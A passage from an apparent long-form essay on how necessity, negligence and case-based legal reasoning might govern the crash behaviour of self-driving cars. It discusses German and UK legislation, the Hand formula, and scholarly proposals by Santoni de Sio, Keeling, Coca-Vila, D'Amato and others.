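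Von Ungern-Sternberg (2017), in *Autonomous Driving*, argues that the ruling does not prohibit a government from ordering cars to kill an uninvolved person to save a larger number, although it seems to. When soldiers shoot down a plane, the state itself kills people, whereas traffic regulation is meant to protect the lives of everyone on the road, and a rule that reduces deaths serves that purpose. Governments already distribute risks of death in advance without violating anyone's dignity. For example, compulsory vaccination very occasionally kills someone, and the rules for allocating donated organs leave some patients to die on the waiting list. She concludes that a state may require cars to minimise deaths, but has no duty to do so.

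Von Ungern-Sternberg's vaccination example is a good answer to the claim that dignity forbids any such rule. But nobody giving a vaccine knows which recipient will be harmed, whereas a car about to swerve has detected a particular cyclist. She would reply that the programmer and the legislature know nothing about that cyclist when they write the rule. The disagreement is therefore about whether the decision is made when the government adopts the rule, which would resemble vaccination, or when the car swerves, which would be closer to shooting down the plane. The Constitutional Court has not ruled on that question.

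In 2006 the court ruled that the state may not authorise a pilot to shoot down the plane, but it left open how a criminal court should treat a pilot who did so anyway. A programmer needs to know what the state may authorise, so this judgement is more useful than a criminal trial of the pilot would have been.

### Santoni de Sio's proposal

Santoni de Sio tries to turn the law of necessity into guidelines for crash software. He draws on the law because judges have had to reach clear answers about real emergencies, and because legal rules are often workable compromises between people who disagree. He does not think judges have special insight into morality. He proposes nine tentative principles, and the most important is that cars must not systematically hit people who would have been safe but for the car's decision.

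He accepts that programming a car to kill might be lawful in a very unusual case, and invents one to match *Re A*. Six vehicles are about to fall off a bridge because one of them, containing only a small child, is out of control. Aisha has programmed her car to push that vehicle off the bridge if this is the only way to save the others. The child would have died anyway, so Aisha's position resembles that of the surgeons in *Re A*. He admits that no current car could establish all of this from its sensors, and he uses the example largely to show how much would have to be true before a court might approve.

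His other main objection to minimising harm is that some goods are incommensurable, meaning that nobody can properly compare them on a single scale. He distinguishes three versions of this idea, and each attacks a different part of Goodall's formula:

- There may be no objective scale on which to compare one life with another, in which case the severity function s(x) does not exist.
- A scale may exist, but nobody has the information or time to apply it in an emergency. Better sensors and faster computers could reduce this problem, though they would not reveal the long-term effects of a policy on public trust.
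- Each person may have a right to life that others cannot trade against anyone else's. The formula would then go wrong when it adds up harms to different people, however accurate the numbers were.

The third version is the most damaging to a minimal-harm rule, because no amount of data could answer it. It is also the version a utilitarian has least reason to accept. Santoni de Sio thinks that a car may still destroy property to save a life, despite all these difficulties. He also mentions the view that an act that could not be justified to save two people might be justified to prevent a large enough catastrophe, such as a thousand deaths. Civilian cars are unlikely to face such a choice.

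Several of his principles concern what road users owe one another. A car should hit another vehicle rather than a pedestrian or cyclist, even if the pedestrian was careless, because drivers bring the greater danger to the road. It should not choose to hit a vehicle because it has the best safety features, since that would penalise people for buying safer cars. Each rule is sensible on its own, but the first is hard to reconcile with his ban on hitting people who would otherwise have been safe, because the other vehicle's occupants may have had nothing to do with the emergency. He does not explain how a car should choose between an uninvolved driver and a pedestrian already in its path.

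He is also undecided about passengers. He thinks the duty to avoid pedestrians is probably strict enough to require a car to sacrifice its passenger when there is no other way. But he adds that manufacturers should not be allowed to program cars to do this, because they also have a duty to their customers. He proposes designing roads and vehicles so that the choice hardly ever arises. That is good engineering advice, but it leaves the software without an instruction for when the choice does arise.

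### Keeling's reply

In 2018 the philosopher Geoff Keeling replied that this proposal does not achieve its aim. Santoni de Sio turned to the law because people disagree about moral principles, but his rules depend on a right to life that overrides the number of lives at stake and on the claim that lives are incommensurable. Utilitarians reject both, and the proposal gives them no reason to change their minds or to accept the rules while still disagreeing about the principles.

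Keeling instead examines the conditions in which necessity has succeeded as a defence, setting aside the moral reasons that lawyers offer for it. He argues that a restricted form of the Pareto principle captures those conditions. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The principle is attractive because people with very different moral theories can agree on it. A utilitarian sees greater total welfare, and a contractualist, who asks what rules people could reasonably accept, sees nobody with grounds for complaint. A deontologist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever their results, may see nobody used for another's benefit.

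The principle fits the two English cases fairly well. In *Re A*, Rosie was going to die whatever the doctors did. The operation saved her sister Gracie but shortened Rosie's life by several months, so it was almost a Pareto improvement. In *Dudley and Stephens*, the boy was likely to die but might have lived if a ship had appeared in time, and Lord Coleridge stressed that the killing had removed any chance he had. It benefited the three men but harmed the boy, so the principle did not justify it.

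Keeling's answer is partial, as he acknowledges. It works when one option is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it will hit a pedestrian and then a wall, but it could steer straight into the wall with the same effect on its passenger. Under his principle, the car should steer into the wall, and nobody would object. Most of the hard cases involve moving a danger from one person to another, and the principle doesn't settle those. His criticism of Santoni de Sio is sound if the aim is to get every moral theorist to agree, but it matters less if the aim is a tolerable compromise, because people obey many laws whose reasons they reject.

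### Coca-Vila's alternative

The criminal-law scholar Ivó Coca-Vila also rejects the idea that necessity means choosing the smallest total harm. He argues that liberal legal systems treat people as separate individuals with rights, and that society is not a larger being whose losses a court could add up. He instead builds an order of priority from the defences in German criminal law.

A person in danger must normally bear the harm himself, even if he did nothing to deserve it. He may divert the danger to someone responsible for creating it, unless the interest he protects is far less important than the one he harms. Under section 34 of the German Criminal Code, he may divert it to an uninvolved person only if the interest he protects substantially outweighs the one he harms. Even then, the uninvolved person does not have to accept death or a life-changing injury. Coca-Vila regards this obligation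 to accept lesser harm as a limited duty of solidarity between citizens. The number of people in danger makes no difference, because each life has the same value and the values cannot be added together.

Coca-Vila tests the scheme on five invented crashes. In one, ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. He would have the car hit the young adults, because they helped to cause the danger and he gives no weight to how many people would die. In another, a car with failing brakes can save its passenger only by entering an emergency braking lane where two children are playing. He would have the car enter the lane and kill them. He reasons that the lane exists to receive such cars, so anyone in it already bears that risk, and the car is not diverting the danger to them.

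When neither potential victim has a better claim, Coca-Vila proposes a lottery. His example is a car that must either hit a careless pedestrian or brake so hard that a motorcyclist following too closely will die. The pedestrian and the motorcyclist are equally to blame and equally exposed, and a random choice gives each the same chance of being spared. Justice Baldwin also favoured a lottery for the lifeboat, and von Ungern-Sternberg proposes a random generator for any choice between one life and another, including the passenger's. Software could at least run a lottery quickly and without cheating, which frightened sailors could not do.

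Coca-Vila's scheme depends on who bears the danger to begin with, which can be hard to decide. He looks at how the law expects events to unfold, not simply at where the car was heading, because that would reverse the result in the braking-lane case. The law's expectations are clear enough for a lane built for emergencies, but not for an ordinary street. If a legislature announced that cars would swerve into cycle lanes to avoid pedestrians, cyclists might then count as having always borne that risk, so the rule would have created the facts that are supposed to justify it.

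Von Ungern-Sternberg reaches a similar conclusion and is content to let legislatures decide. The risk of being hit by a car that cannot stop might fall on everyone within reach of it, on all road users, on people in the carriageway, or only on people in the car's own lane. Lawyers have never needed to choose between these groups, but the choice would determine whom the car could lawfully hit. She thinks the best argument for a narrow group is predictability, since people can protect themselves more easily from a car that stays in its lane.

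### What German law has settled

Germany has moved part of this subject from the courts to legislation. A former judge of the Constitutional Court chaired the 2017 ethics commission that wrote Rule 9. The commission's Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, which matches the cases about docks. In Rule 8, the commission acknowledges that a true choice between one life and another depends on the situation and cannot be programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission explained that a driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, though perhaps without blame, which is again the distinction between justification and excuse. It added that such verdicts, reached after the event, are hard to turn into instructions beforehand.

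The commission could not agree on whether the number of victims should matter. It refused to let cars sacrifice one person to save several others, citing the aircraft ruling, but thought that reducing the number of victims might be acceptable when all of them were already in immediate danger. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls its findings "rather cryptic", though they may simply be an honest record of disagreement between experts.

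The Autonomous Driving Act followed in July 2021. Under section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The Act omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims against each other and its protection for uninvolved people.

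Under a German decree of June 2022, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering people outside must not give those people's lives lower priority than the occupants' lives. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule", after the Mercedes-Benz executive's remarks in 2016. An EU regulation of August 2022 on fully automated vehicles likewise prohibits weighing personal characteristics and favouring occupants. It also requires manufacturers to minimise risks to all road users and to consider how vulnerable they are. Neither measure specifies whether a car may endanger one person to spare five.

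Kirchmair, Paulo's co-author, regards that silence as the Act's main defect. If legislators don't answer the question, manufacturers will, and they have commercial reasons to avoid discussing it. He argues that the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention neither requires nor forbids a rule that favours the larger group. The state's duty to protect life may still count in favour of such a rule, because any other policy would lead to more deaths overall. He also thinks the comparison with hijacked aircraft is misleading, because a car usually chooses between probabilities of injury and everyone who uses the roads shares the risk. He suggests that people who did not know whether they would be in the larger or the smaller group would have reason to prefer the rule that saves more lives.

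Kirchmair is right that a car will do something whether or not the law provides for it, so failing to legislate is not neutral. His argument about shared risk is weaker. Someone who often walks and never rides in an autonomous car faces different risks from its regular passengers, and a rule that saved more people in total could still make her less safe. That depends on how often each kind of crash happens, and he gives no figures for this.

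### The doctrines applied to the swerve example

In the swerve example, the four main sets of rules would treat the two alternatives to braking as follows:

| Rules | Swerve right, towards the cyclist | Swerve left, into the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Santoni de Sio | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Keeling | No answer | No answer |
| Coca-Vila | Forbidden | Depends on the injury and on whether the pedestrian was careless |
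| German Act and 2022 decree | No clear answer | Allowed, and probably preferred |

Keeling's principle gives no answer because each option puts a different person at risk, so switching between them always leaves somebody worse off. Under the German rules, the duty to reduce harm favours hitting the barrier, and the decree prevents the manufacturer from giving its passenger priority. Coca-Vila suggests that the car might be allowed to shift a moderate injury from a careful pedestrian to the passenger, but probably not from a careless one. He says the car would not be allowed to break even one of another person's bones to save the life of a motorcyclist riding without a helmet.

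*United States v. Bailey* (1980) also makes hitting the cyclist harder to defend. In that case, the US Supreme Court explained that necessity fails as a defence if the defendant had a reasonable, legal way to avoid the harm. Steering into the barrier would spare both the pedestrian and the cyclist. If that counts as reasonable despite the passenger's injury, necessity would not be a defence for hitting the cyclist.

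The conflict with a minimal-harm rule is clearest if the barrier is removed. Suppose a death counts for twice as much as a catastrophic injury (D = 2C). Braking then has an expected harm of 0.6C, and swerving right has 0.2 × 2C = 0.4C, so under the minimal-harm rule the car would swerve towards the cyclist. Santoni de Sio and Coca-Vila would both keep it in its lane, accepting more expected harm to avoid endangering an uninvolved person.

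Part of Coca-Vila's position can be expressed as a stricter version of the same calculation. Let the car move a danger to an uninvolved person only if

expected harm avoided > k × expected harm imposed

where k is a number greater than one. A minimal-harm rule sets k at one. In this case the ratio of harm avoided to harm imposed is 0.6C / 0.4C = 1.5, so the car stays in its lane if k is 1.5 or more. Coca-Vila would resist reducing the test to arithmetic, and he would still refuse to add up harms to several people or to impose a life-changing injury. But he does accept that probability belongs in the balance, and the formula shows what is missing. If the risk to the cyclist were 1% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 30, and it is hard to believe that a court would call the swerve wrong simply because the cyclist had been safe before.

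No court has said how large k should be. The killing cases involved certain or nearly certain deaths, and the property cases involved no injury to the person who bore the loss, so neither group covers a small risk imposed on a stranger. Negligence cases regularly deal with such risks, and the Hand formula offers a way to compare them.

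## Can the law of negligence be turned into a driving rule?

Most lawsuits over road accidents are negligence claims. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused an injury of a foreseeable kind. Courts have applied this test to drivers for about as long as there have been cars, so negligence cases cover far more ordinary driving than necessity cases do. But they contain few numbers a programmer could use, because a judge or jury only has to decide whether one person was careful enough.

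### The reasonable person and foreseeable risks

Courts measure care by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, illustrates this with *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. When it burned, the court refused to excuse him for following his own best judgement. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified driver. A court would therefore probably not excuse a manufacturer because its software was still learning.

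The reasonable person also differs from the average person, who, as Rane points out, may occasionally do unreasonable things like texting while driving. So a developer can't find the legal standard by recording thousands of drivers and copying what they typically do.

A reasonable person guards only against risks she could foresee. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), an exceptionally severe frost damaged a fire plug that had worked for years, and water flooded the claimant's house. The court found no negligence, because the company only had to prepare for ordinary frosts. But a reasonable person does not have to guard against every foreseeable risk. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Balls had left the ground perhaps six times in thirty years, so the club could have foreseen the accident. The House of Lords still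 found the club not negligent, because the chance of hitting anybody was so small.

### The Hand formula

*United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) is the best-known attempt to express this reasoning as a formula. In January 1944, a tug's crew carelessly handled the mooring lines of a group of barges at a New York pier, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller pierced her hull below the waterline. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking, because the employee who looked after her had been ashore since the previous afternoon. She sank with her cargo of flour.

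The court had to decide whether the barge owner's own carelessness should reduce the compensation it received. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the answer depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was careless if

B < P × L

Hand gave no figures. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges, so it was fair to expect the owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

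An invented example shows how the formula would apply to a car. A self-driving car is about to pass a row of parked vehicles, and a child might run out from between them. Slowing down costs 2 cents of time on each passage and cuts the chance of a $3 million injury by 1 in 50 million. The expected saving is

$3,000,000 / 50,000,000 = $0.06

Slowing saves 6 cents and costs 2, so reasonable care requires it. P here is the amount by which slowing reduces the risk, because injuries that would happen even if the car slowed should not count as a benefit.

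The same test shows when to stop reducing speed. If slowing further cost another 3 cents and cut the risk by another 1 in 150 million, it would save only 2 cents, so the formula would not require it. The result depends on the value placed on the injury. If that value were below $1 million, even the first reduction in speed would cost more than it saved. The formula does not settle whether court awards can supply such values.

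Courts apply the formula less mechanically than this. D'Amato and colleagues quote California's jury instruction on careful driving, which requires drivers to keep a lookout and control their speed but includes no arithmetic. Some English judges have rejected part of the comparison. In *Bolton*, Lord Reid said that the difficulty of taking precautions should not count, and that a club should not play cricket on a ground where it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. The formula is therefore one influential account of reasonable care, and a manufacturer that satisfied it could still lose in court.

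### Care before the emergency

In *Carroll Towing*, the owner should have acted hours before the barge began to leak. The car in the parked-vehicles example should slow down before any child appears. Negligence law mostly requires drivers to take this kind of early precaution, such as driving at a sensible speed, keeping enough distance from the vehicle in front, and watching places where somebody might step out. The most effective precautions are no longer available once a collision is imminent.

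This changes how a court would look at the swerve example. A lawyer for the injured person would start by asking why the car was going too fast to stop. If the pedestrian came out from behind a parked van, driving more slowly might have protected all three people. Much of the writing about crash dilemmas leaves this out because its scenarios begin after the car could have slowed down.

The formula is harder to apply once the emergency has begun. If there is no barrier and a death counts for twice as much as a catastrophic injury, swerving towards the cyclist avoids more expected harm than it imposes. If the cyclist's injuries count as the burden of a precaution, then B is smaller than P × L and the car must swerve. The formula is then the same as the minimal-harm rule with k, the weight given to harm imposed on an uninvolved person, set at one.

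*Carroll Towing* is poor authority for that conclusion. The burden in that case was the barge owner's own cost of keeping an employee on board, so Hand was not deciding whether someone may protect one stranger by endangering another. *Guyton v. City of Los Angeles* (1959), a California appeal decision, requires drivers to swerve as well as brake when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. But "reasonable" does not specify how much danger a driver may create for somebody else, so negligence cases do not supply a value for k either.

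### A planner built on the duty of care

D'Amato and colleagues avoid the problem by not weighing one person's safety against another's. Their project began at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. Their co-author Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that the team wanted to know whether this policy applied to automated driving, and when a car could ethically break a traffic law.

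Their answer takes the form of instructions for a motion planner, the software that works out a car's path over roughly the next ten seconds. In normal driving, the planner obeys the traffic code, keeps everyone outside the duty of care envelope (the smallest acceptable gap), and tries to maintain a larger gap for passenger comfort. If somebody comes too close but no collision is likely, the car must restore the gap without breaking the code. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through four steps, moving to the next only if it can't find a suitable path:

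1. Avoid the collision, keep the required distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
2. Allow the car to come too close to the person or object it is about to hit, but to nobody else, and still obey the code.
3. Break the code if this avoids the collision, provided that the car keeps its distance from everyone else and can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state by the end of the planned path.
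4. Brake and steer as hard as the car can to make the collision less severe, while keeping its distance from everyone else.

The third step uses the defence of necessity to resolve conflicts between the traffic code and the duty of care. A car may exceed the speed limit to escape a side impact if braking would not work, but not just to keep up with traffic, even though human drivers routinely do. If the car caused the emergency itself, its maker might lose the necessity defence. D'Amato and colleagues would still have the car break the code to avoid hurting someone, on ethical grounds.

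The planner may interpret the code where it is vague. For example, it can treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and cross into the opposite lane when this is reasonably safe. Appeal decisions help with some of these interpretations. In *Tozier v. Jarvis* (1985), a Florida court held that the presumption against the rear driver in a rear-end collision can fail if the vehicle in front stopped unexpectedly. In another Florida case, *State v. Clancey* (2009), the court read a parking rule literally and treated stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb as sufficient grounds for a traffic stop.

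The planner sets the order in which a car should give things up, but D'Amato and colleagues do not give distances for the duty of care envelope. They say it should depend on speed, road surface, weather, other people's likely behaviour and whether the other road user is in a vehicle. They also warn against choosing a large distance, because a car that needs too much space will rule out safe escape routes. An engineer therefore still has to decide how close is too close, as a court would in a negligence case.

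The moral argument also has a gap. Gerdes says that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. But the planner treats whoever the car is about to hit as the hazard, even if the car's own failure put that person in danger. Suppose the car's sensors miss a pedestrian on a crossing until it is too late to stop. She has done nothing wrong, yet the planner is not allowed to bring the car too close to anyone else to save her. Her conduct does not justify that rule, though it may still be right because the others are innocent too.

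Gerdes's more practical defence is that nobody can reliably predict how other road users will react or how badly an impact will injure them, so a car cannot reliably calculate the least harmful crash. This is persuasive when the predicted harms are close, but less so when the car could avoid killing somebody by passing slightly too close to a cyclist, which the planner would also forbid. In 2023 Gerdes said that Ford was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

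### Computing foreseeability

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose software that uses the Hand formula itself to assess whether an autonomous vehicle's behaviour was legally acceptable. Manufacturers currently set ranges for variables such as speed and treat events within them as foreseeable. Kraus and colleagues object that these ranges can miss rare but serious events and depend too heavily on simulation.

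Their method begins with a library of traffic situations. One expert builds a set of scenarios for a manoeuvre such as changing lanes, and another checks that the scenarios and the car's responses are reasonable. The result is a model of a reasonable autonomous vehicle, which a program would compare with the real one in three calculations:

- **Burden** is the difference between the cost of the real car's best plan, by its own reckoning, and the cost of the plan a reasonable car would have followed. Cost includes time, comfort and safety.
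- **Probability** is the chance of each outcome, calculated from a chosen moment before the accident.
- **Loss** is the cost of each outcome, taken from a table based on insurance or court payments.

If the burden is less than the expected loss, the program classifies the event as foreseeable and the car's behaviour as unacceptable.

Kraus and colleagues work through two invented cases with illustrative figures. In one, a car is speeding through a quiet neighbourhood when a child follows a ball into the road. In the other, the same thing happens on a busy highway, where the car is travelling below the speed limit but the vehicle behind would hit it if it stopped suddenly. The losses come from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, which puts a death at $1,869,000, a serious injury at $162,000 and no injury at $7,100.

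| | Neighbourhood | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the real car's plan | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| Cost of the reasonable car's plan | 37,000 | 1,914,000 |
| Burden | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Chance of death | 60% | 45% |
| Chance of serious injury | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of no accident | 15% | 40% |
| Expected loss | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Result | Foreseeable | Not foreseeable |

Both results look sensible, but this is a position paper, and the team has not run the method on real accidents or compared it with court decisions. The examples also reveal a problem with the definition. If the child on the highway were certain to die, the expected loss would rise to $1,869,000. That is still less than the burden of $1,878,000, so the program would classify a certain death as unforeseeable. The comparison shows only that stopping would be at least as dangerous as continuing. Courts can ask first whether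 somebody could have foreseen the harm and then, as a separate question, whether they should have done more to prevent it, as the House of Lords did in *Bolton*.

The result also depends on when the calculation is made. Kraus and colleagues assess the neighbourhood crash three seconds beforehand, because at four seconds the car predicts no accident. Their figures for four seconds give an expected loss of only $7,100. If the burden stayed at 28,000, the crash would count as unforeseeable, even though the car was speeding where children play. They acknowledge that timing matters and that acting earlier would probably be less of a burden. But a calculation that starts with the car's prediction of a crash can miss the obvious precaution, which was to drive at a lawful speed before the ball appeared.

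The highway case also involves a choice between people, because most of the burden is the danger to the car's own passengers. The formula therefore weighs their lives against the child's. D'Amato and colleagues designed their planner to avoid that comparison, but the formula makes it implicitly, under the term "burden".

### When the defendant is a manufacturer

In a negligence claim against a manufacturer, the court would ask whether the company took reasonable care in designing and testing the car. The injured person could also claim that the design was defective, and the court would then focus on the product more than the company's conduct. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) note in *Mind the Gaps* that courts may judge a design by the state of the art, the available alternatives or what consumers could reasonably expect.

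In many American states, the claimant tries to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury. This is easy to do badly with software, because after a crash an expert can nearly always describe a line of code that would have avoided it. A fair comparison covers both designs in every situation the cars are likely to meet, since a change that saves one pedestrian may injure other people elsewhere. Scale also makes rare accidents foreseeable. If a fleet drives past rows of parked cars 100 million times a year, the precaution in the earlier example costs $2 million and prevents two $3 million injuries on average, so the company can't plausibly say that it never expected them.

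Sartor and colleagues would hold automated cars and human drivers to the same duty of care, mainly out of fairness to other road users. Kraus and colleagues prefer a separate standard. An automated car may predict a fast-moving collision better than a person, but may not recognise what a cyclist intends when she tries to make eye contact before crossing. A single standard could so excuse failures the machine should have avoided and penalise failures it couldn't avoid. But the cyclist still needs the car to recognise her intention, so human ability seems a sensible minimum, even if a court expects more where the machine has an advantage.

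Software that chooses what to hit creates an additional legal risk. Jeffrey Gurney's *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016) examines these crash-optimisation algorithms through six invented dilemmas, including Goodall's choice between hitting a motorcyclist with a helmet and one without. If a company programs its cars to hit the helmeted rider, he might sue for battery, which is intentional harmful contact, instead of negligence. That claim would be uncertain because the company knows only that some rider may eventually be hit, and American tort law does not usually treat such statistical knowledge as intent. Gerdes thinks a manufacturer would also face significant liability if its car killed one person to save five, but he cites no court decision on this.

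A manufacturer could point to compliance with industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. UL 4600 requires a written safety case that identifies hazards and gives arguments and test results to show that the car deals with them. IEEE 2846 sets minimum assumptions about how other road users may behave. American courts generally admit compliance as evidence for the defendant and non-compliance as evidence for the claimant, but treat neither as conclusive. Compliance is particularly useful against punitive damages, which punish reckless or malicious conduct, although it may not protect a company that knew about a remaining danger and did nothing. Pennsylvania does not allow compliance as a defence to a strict-liability design claim.

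These standards give a jury something firmer than the word "reasonable", but people from the industry do much of the drafting. As of 2025, no manufacturer of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to following any of the main safety standards. Judge Hand faced a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug companies supplied radios, but he still held the owners liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. UL 4600 also leaves the engineering method to the manufacturer, so complying with it would not determine what a car should do in the swerve example.

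### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Britain has put a version of the reasonable driver standard into legislation. Under section 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The wording resembles that of the existing offence of careless driving, which judges a driver against a competent and careful one.

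The draft statement, in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026), sets the standard at the minimum the Act allows, which is equivalence with careful and competent drivers. The Department argues that this is already higher than the average across all drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted. A stricter requirement might delay cars that would save lives, and would go beyond a draft United Nations regulation that uses almost the same phrase.

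Agreement on the phrase "careful and competent driving" has not produced a definition. The Department asked for evidence on what it means and mostly received lists of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. Participants in its public workshops found the term somewhat ambiguous. Dutch regulators, who are assessing automated lane-keeping systems, define the driver more precisely, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers could at least measure how such people drive.

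The Department for Transport also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show statistically whether a car meets such a target, risks vary between types of road, and police collision data are unreliable in some areas. The department proposes ten behaviour-based principles instead. Under one of them, cars should seek to minimise risk to occupants and other road users, avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, and seek to minimise the potential for harm when risks occur. In the swerve example, this principle seems to favour the barrier. If there were no barrier, the principle would not settle whether the car may endanger the cyclist to reduce the total harm.

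The standard is not yet in operation. Section 2 was still not in force in August 2026, and self-driving vehicles cannot be authorised until both Houses of Parliament approve the statement. In October, the Department was about to analyse the consultation responses, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The trade association supports the proposed standard but wants more guidance on applying it. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the necessary secondary legislation.

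Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver at the wheel. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a human driver. A separate permit route for driverless services had opened in May, but this service did not use it.

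Negligence may matter less to compensation in Britain than the Act's wording suggests. Under section 2 of a different statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, casts doubt on whether this covers the current robotaxis, because a person has to monitor them. If fully driverless cars arrive, the government will use the careful and competent driver standard mainly to decide which of them to allow on the road.

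### Can anyone code "reasonable" in advance?

After an accident, courts decide what was reasonable when they know the facts, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand. Rane describes this as the difference between a rule, such as a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, and a standard, such as a ban on driving too fast for the weather. The law uses standards partly because nobody could list every reasonable action in every possible situation.

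Sartor and colleagues ran into this problem when they translated the junction rules of the UK Highway Code into a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. Simulated vehicles then used the rules before entering a junction. Under Rule 171, drivers must stop behind the line at a stop sign and wait for a safe gap. A program can check whether the car has stopped, but somebody has to define a safe gap. Phrases such as "take extra care" are even harder to define, and Sartor and colleagues accept that they may need to add common-sense rules that the Code leaves out.

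They also separate driving from judging. One part of their simulation records possible violations, and another later decides whether each deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. That separation seems right, because a car can drive without predicting a verdict before every turn. It needs a defensible number for the gap, and its manufacturer needs a record of why it chose that number. A fair court would then ask whether the choice was reasonable given what the company knew at the time, though a jury that has just heard about a child's death may struggle to ignore the outcome.

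Not every precaution needs an exact calculation. In the parked-vehicles example, slowing down is worthwhile for any injury valued above $1 million, so people who value the injury at $2 million and people who value it at $5 million can still write the same rule. The objection is much stronger in an emergency, where a small change in the value of an injury or the weight given to an uninvolved cyclist can reverse the answer.

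The US Supreme Court once tried to write a precise driving rule. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), a train killed a driver whose view of the track had been blocked until he was almost on it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. That rule would be easy to program. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the court considered a driver who had stopped and listened at a crossing but had stayed in his truck. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back. The court limited *Goodman* and left a jury to decide whether the driver had been negligent, given the conditions at that crossing.

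## Can a machine reason from a set of decided cases?

After *Pokora*, American juries had to decide case by case what care required at a railway crossing. An engineer could take a similar approach by giving a machine the past decisions instead of a general rule. Since the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written programs that compare cases, mainly to model how lawyers argue. A few of them now want to use the same methods to govern robots.

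### Cases as sets of factors

Most of these programs descend from HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed to argue about trade secrets. Its successor, CATO, stores each case as an outcome and a set of factors. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, lists 13 factors for each side. If the defendant bribed an employee to get the secret, that favours the plaintiff, who brings the claim. If anyone could discover the secret by taking the product apart, that favours the defendant. The absence of a factor usually favours neither side.

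CATO builds an argument in three steps. First, it cites the past decision for its own side that shares the most factors with the new case. It then argues for the opponent, either by citing an opposing decision or by distinguishing the first one. Finally, it tries to answer the objection. In one of Bench-Capon's examples, a plaintiff whose employee took a bribe cites a case in which the defendant had used deception. The opponent objects that the defendant in the new case deceived nobody, and the plaintiff replies that bribery is just as improper as deception.

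The same method can also produce a bad reply. The plaintiff might answer that the lack of deception is offset by a weakness in the earlier case, where the information was available elsewhere. This reply confuses how the defendant got the information with whether it was secret. Bench-Capon would group the factors under issues, so that the program compares factors only within the same issue. A program for road accidents would need the same grouping, because whether a driver was speeding before an emergency is a separate issue from whether the swerve was justified once the emergency began. A strong case on the second issue should not offset a failure on the first.

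### When an earlier decision forces the next one

HYPO and CATO construct arguments but do not determine which side must win. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, proposed an exact test for this in two versions. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out both formally. Horty treats each decision as a ranking, in which the court places some reason for the winner above everything on the loser's side. A later decision is consistent with the earlier ones if it reverses none of these rankings. If only one outcome is consistent, the court must reach it. If both are, the court may develop the law either way.

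The two versions differ over how much the earlier court held. In the result model, it held only that all the winner's factors together outweighed all the loser's. In the reason model, the judge may have relied on just some of the winner's factors, and those were enough by themselves. Let W be all the winner's factors in the earlier case, R the ones the judge relied on, and O the loser's factors. Let W′ and O′ be the factors on the same two sides in the new case. The earlier decision forces the same outcome when

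Result model: W ⊆ W′ and O′ ⊆ O

Reason model: R ⊆ W′ and O′ ⊆ O

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Both models therefore require that the side that lost the earlier case has no new factor in its favour. The result model also requires the new case to contain every factor that favoured the earlier winner, whereas the reason model requires only the factors the judge relied on.

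An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that four factors matter when a driver has swerved and hit somebody:

- **L1, for liability:** the person hit had been in no danger.
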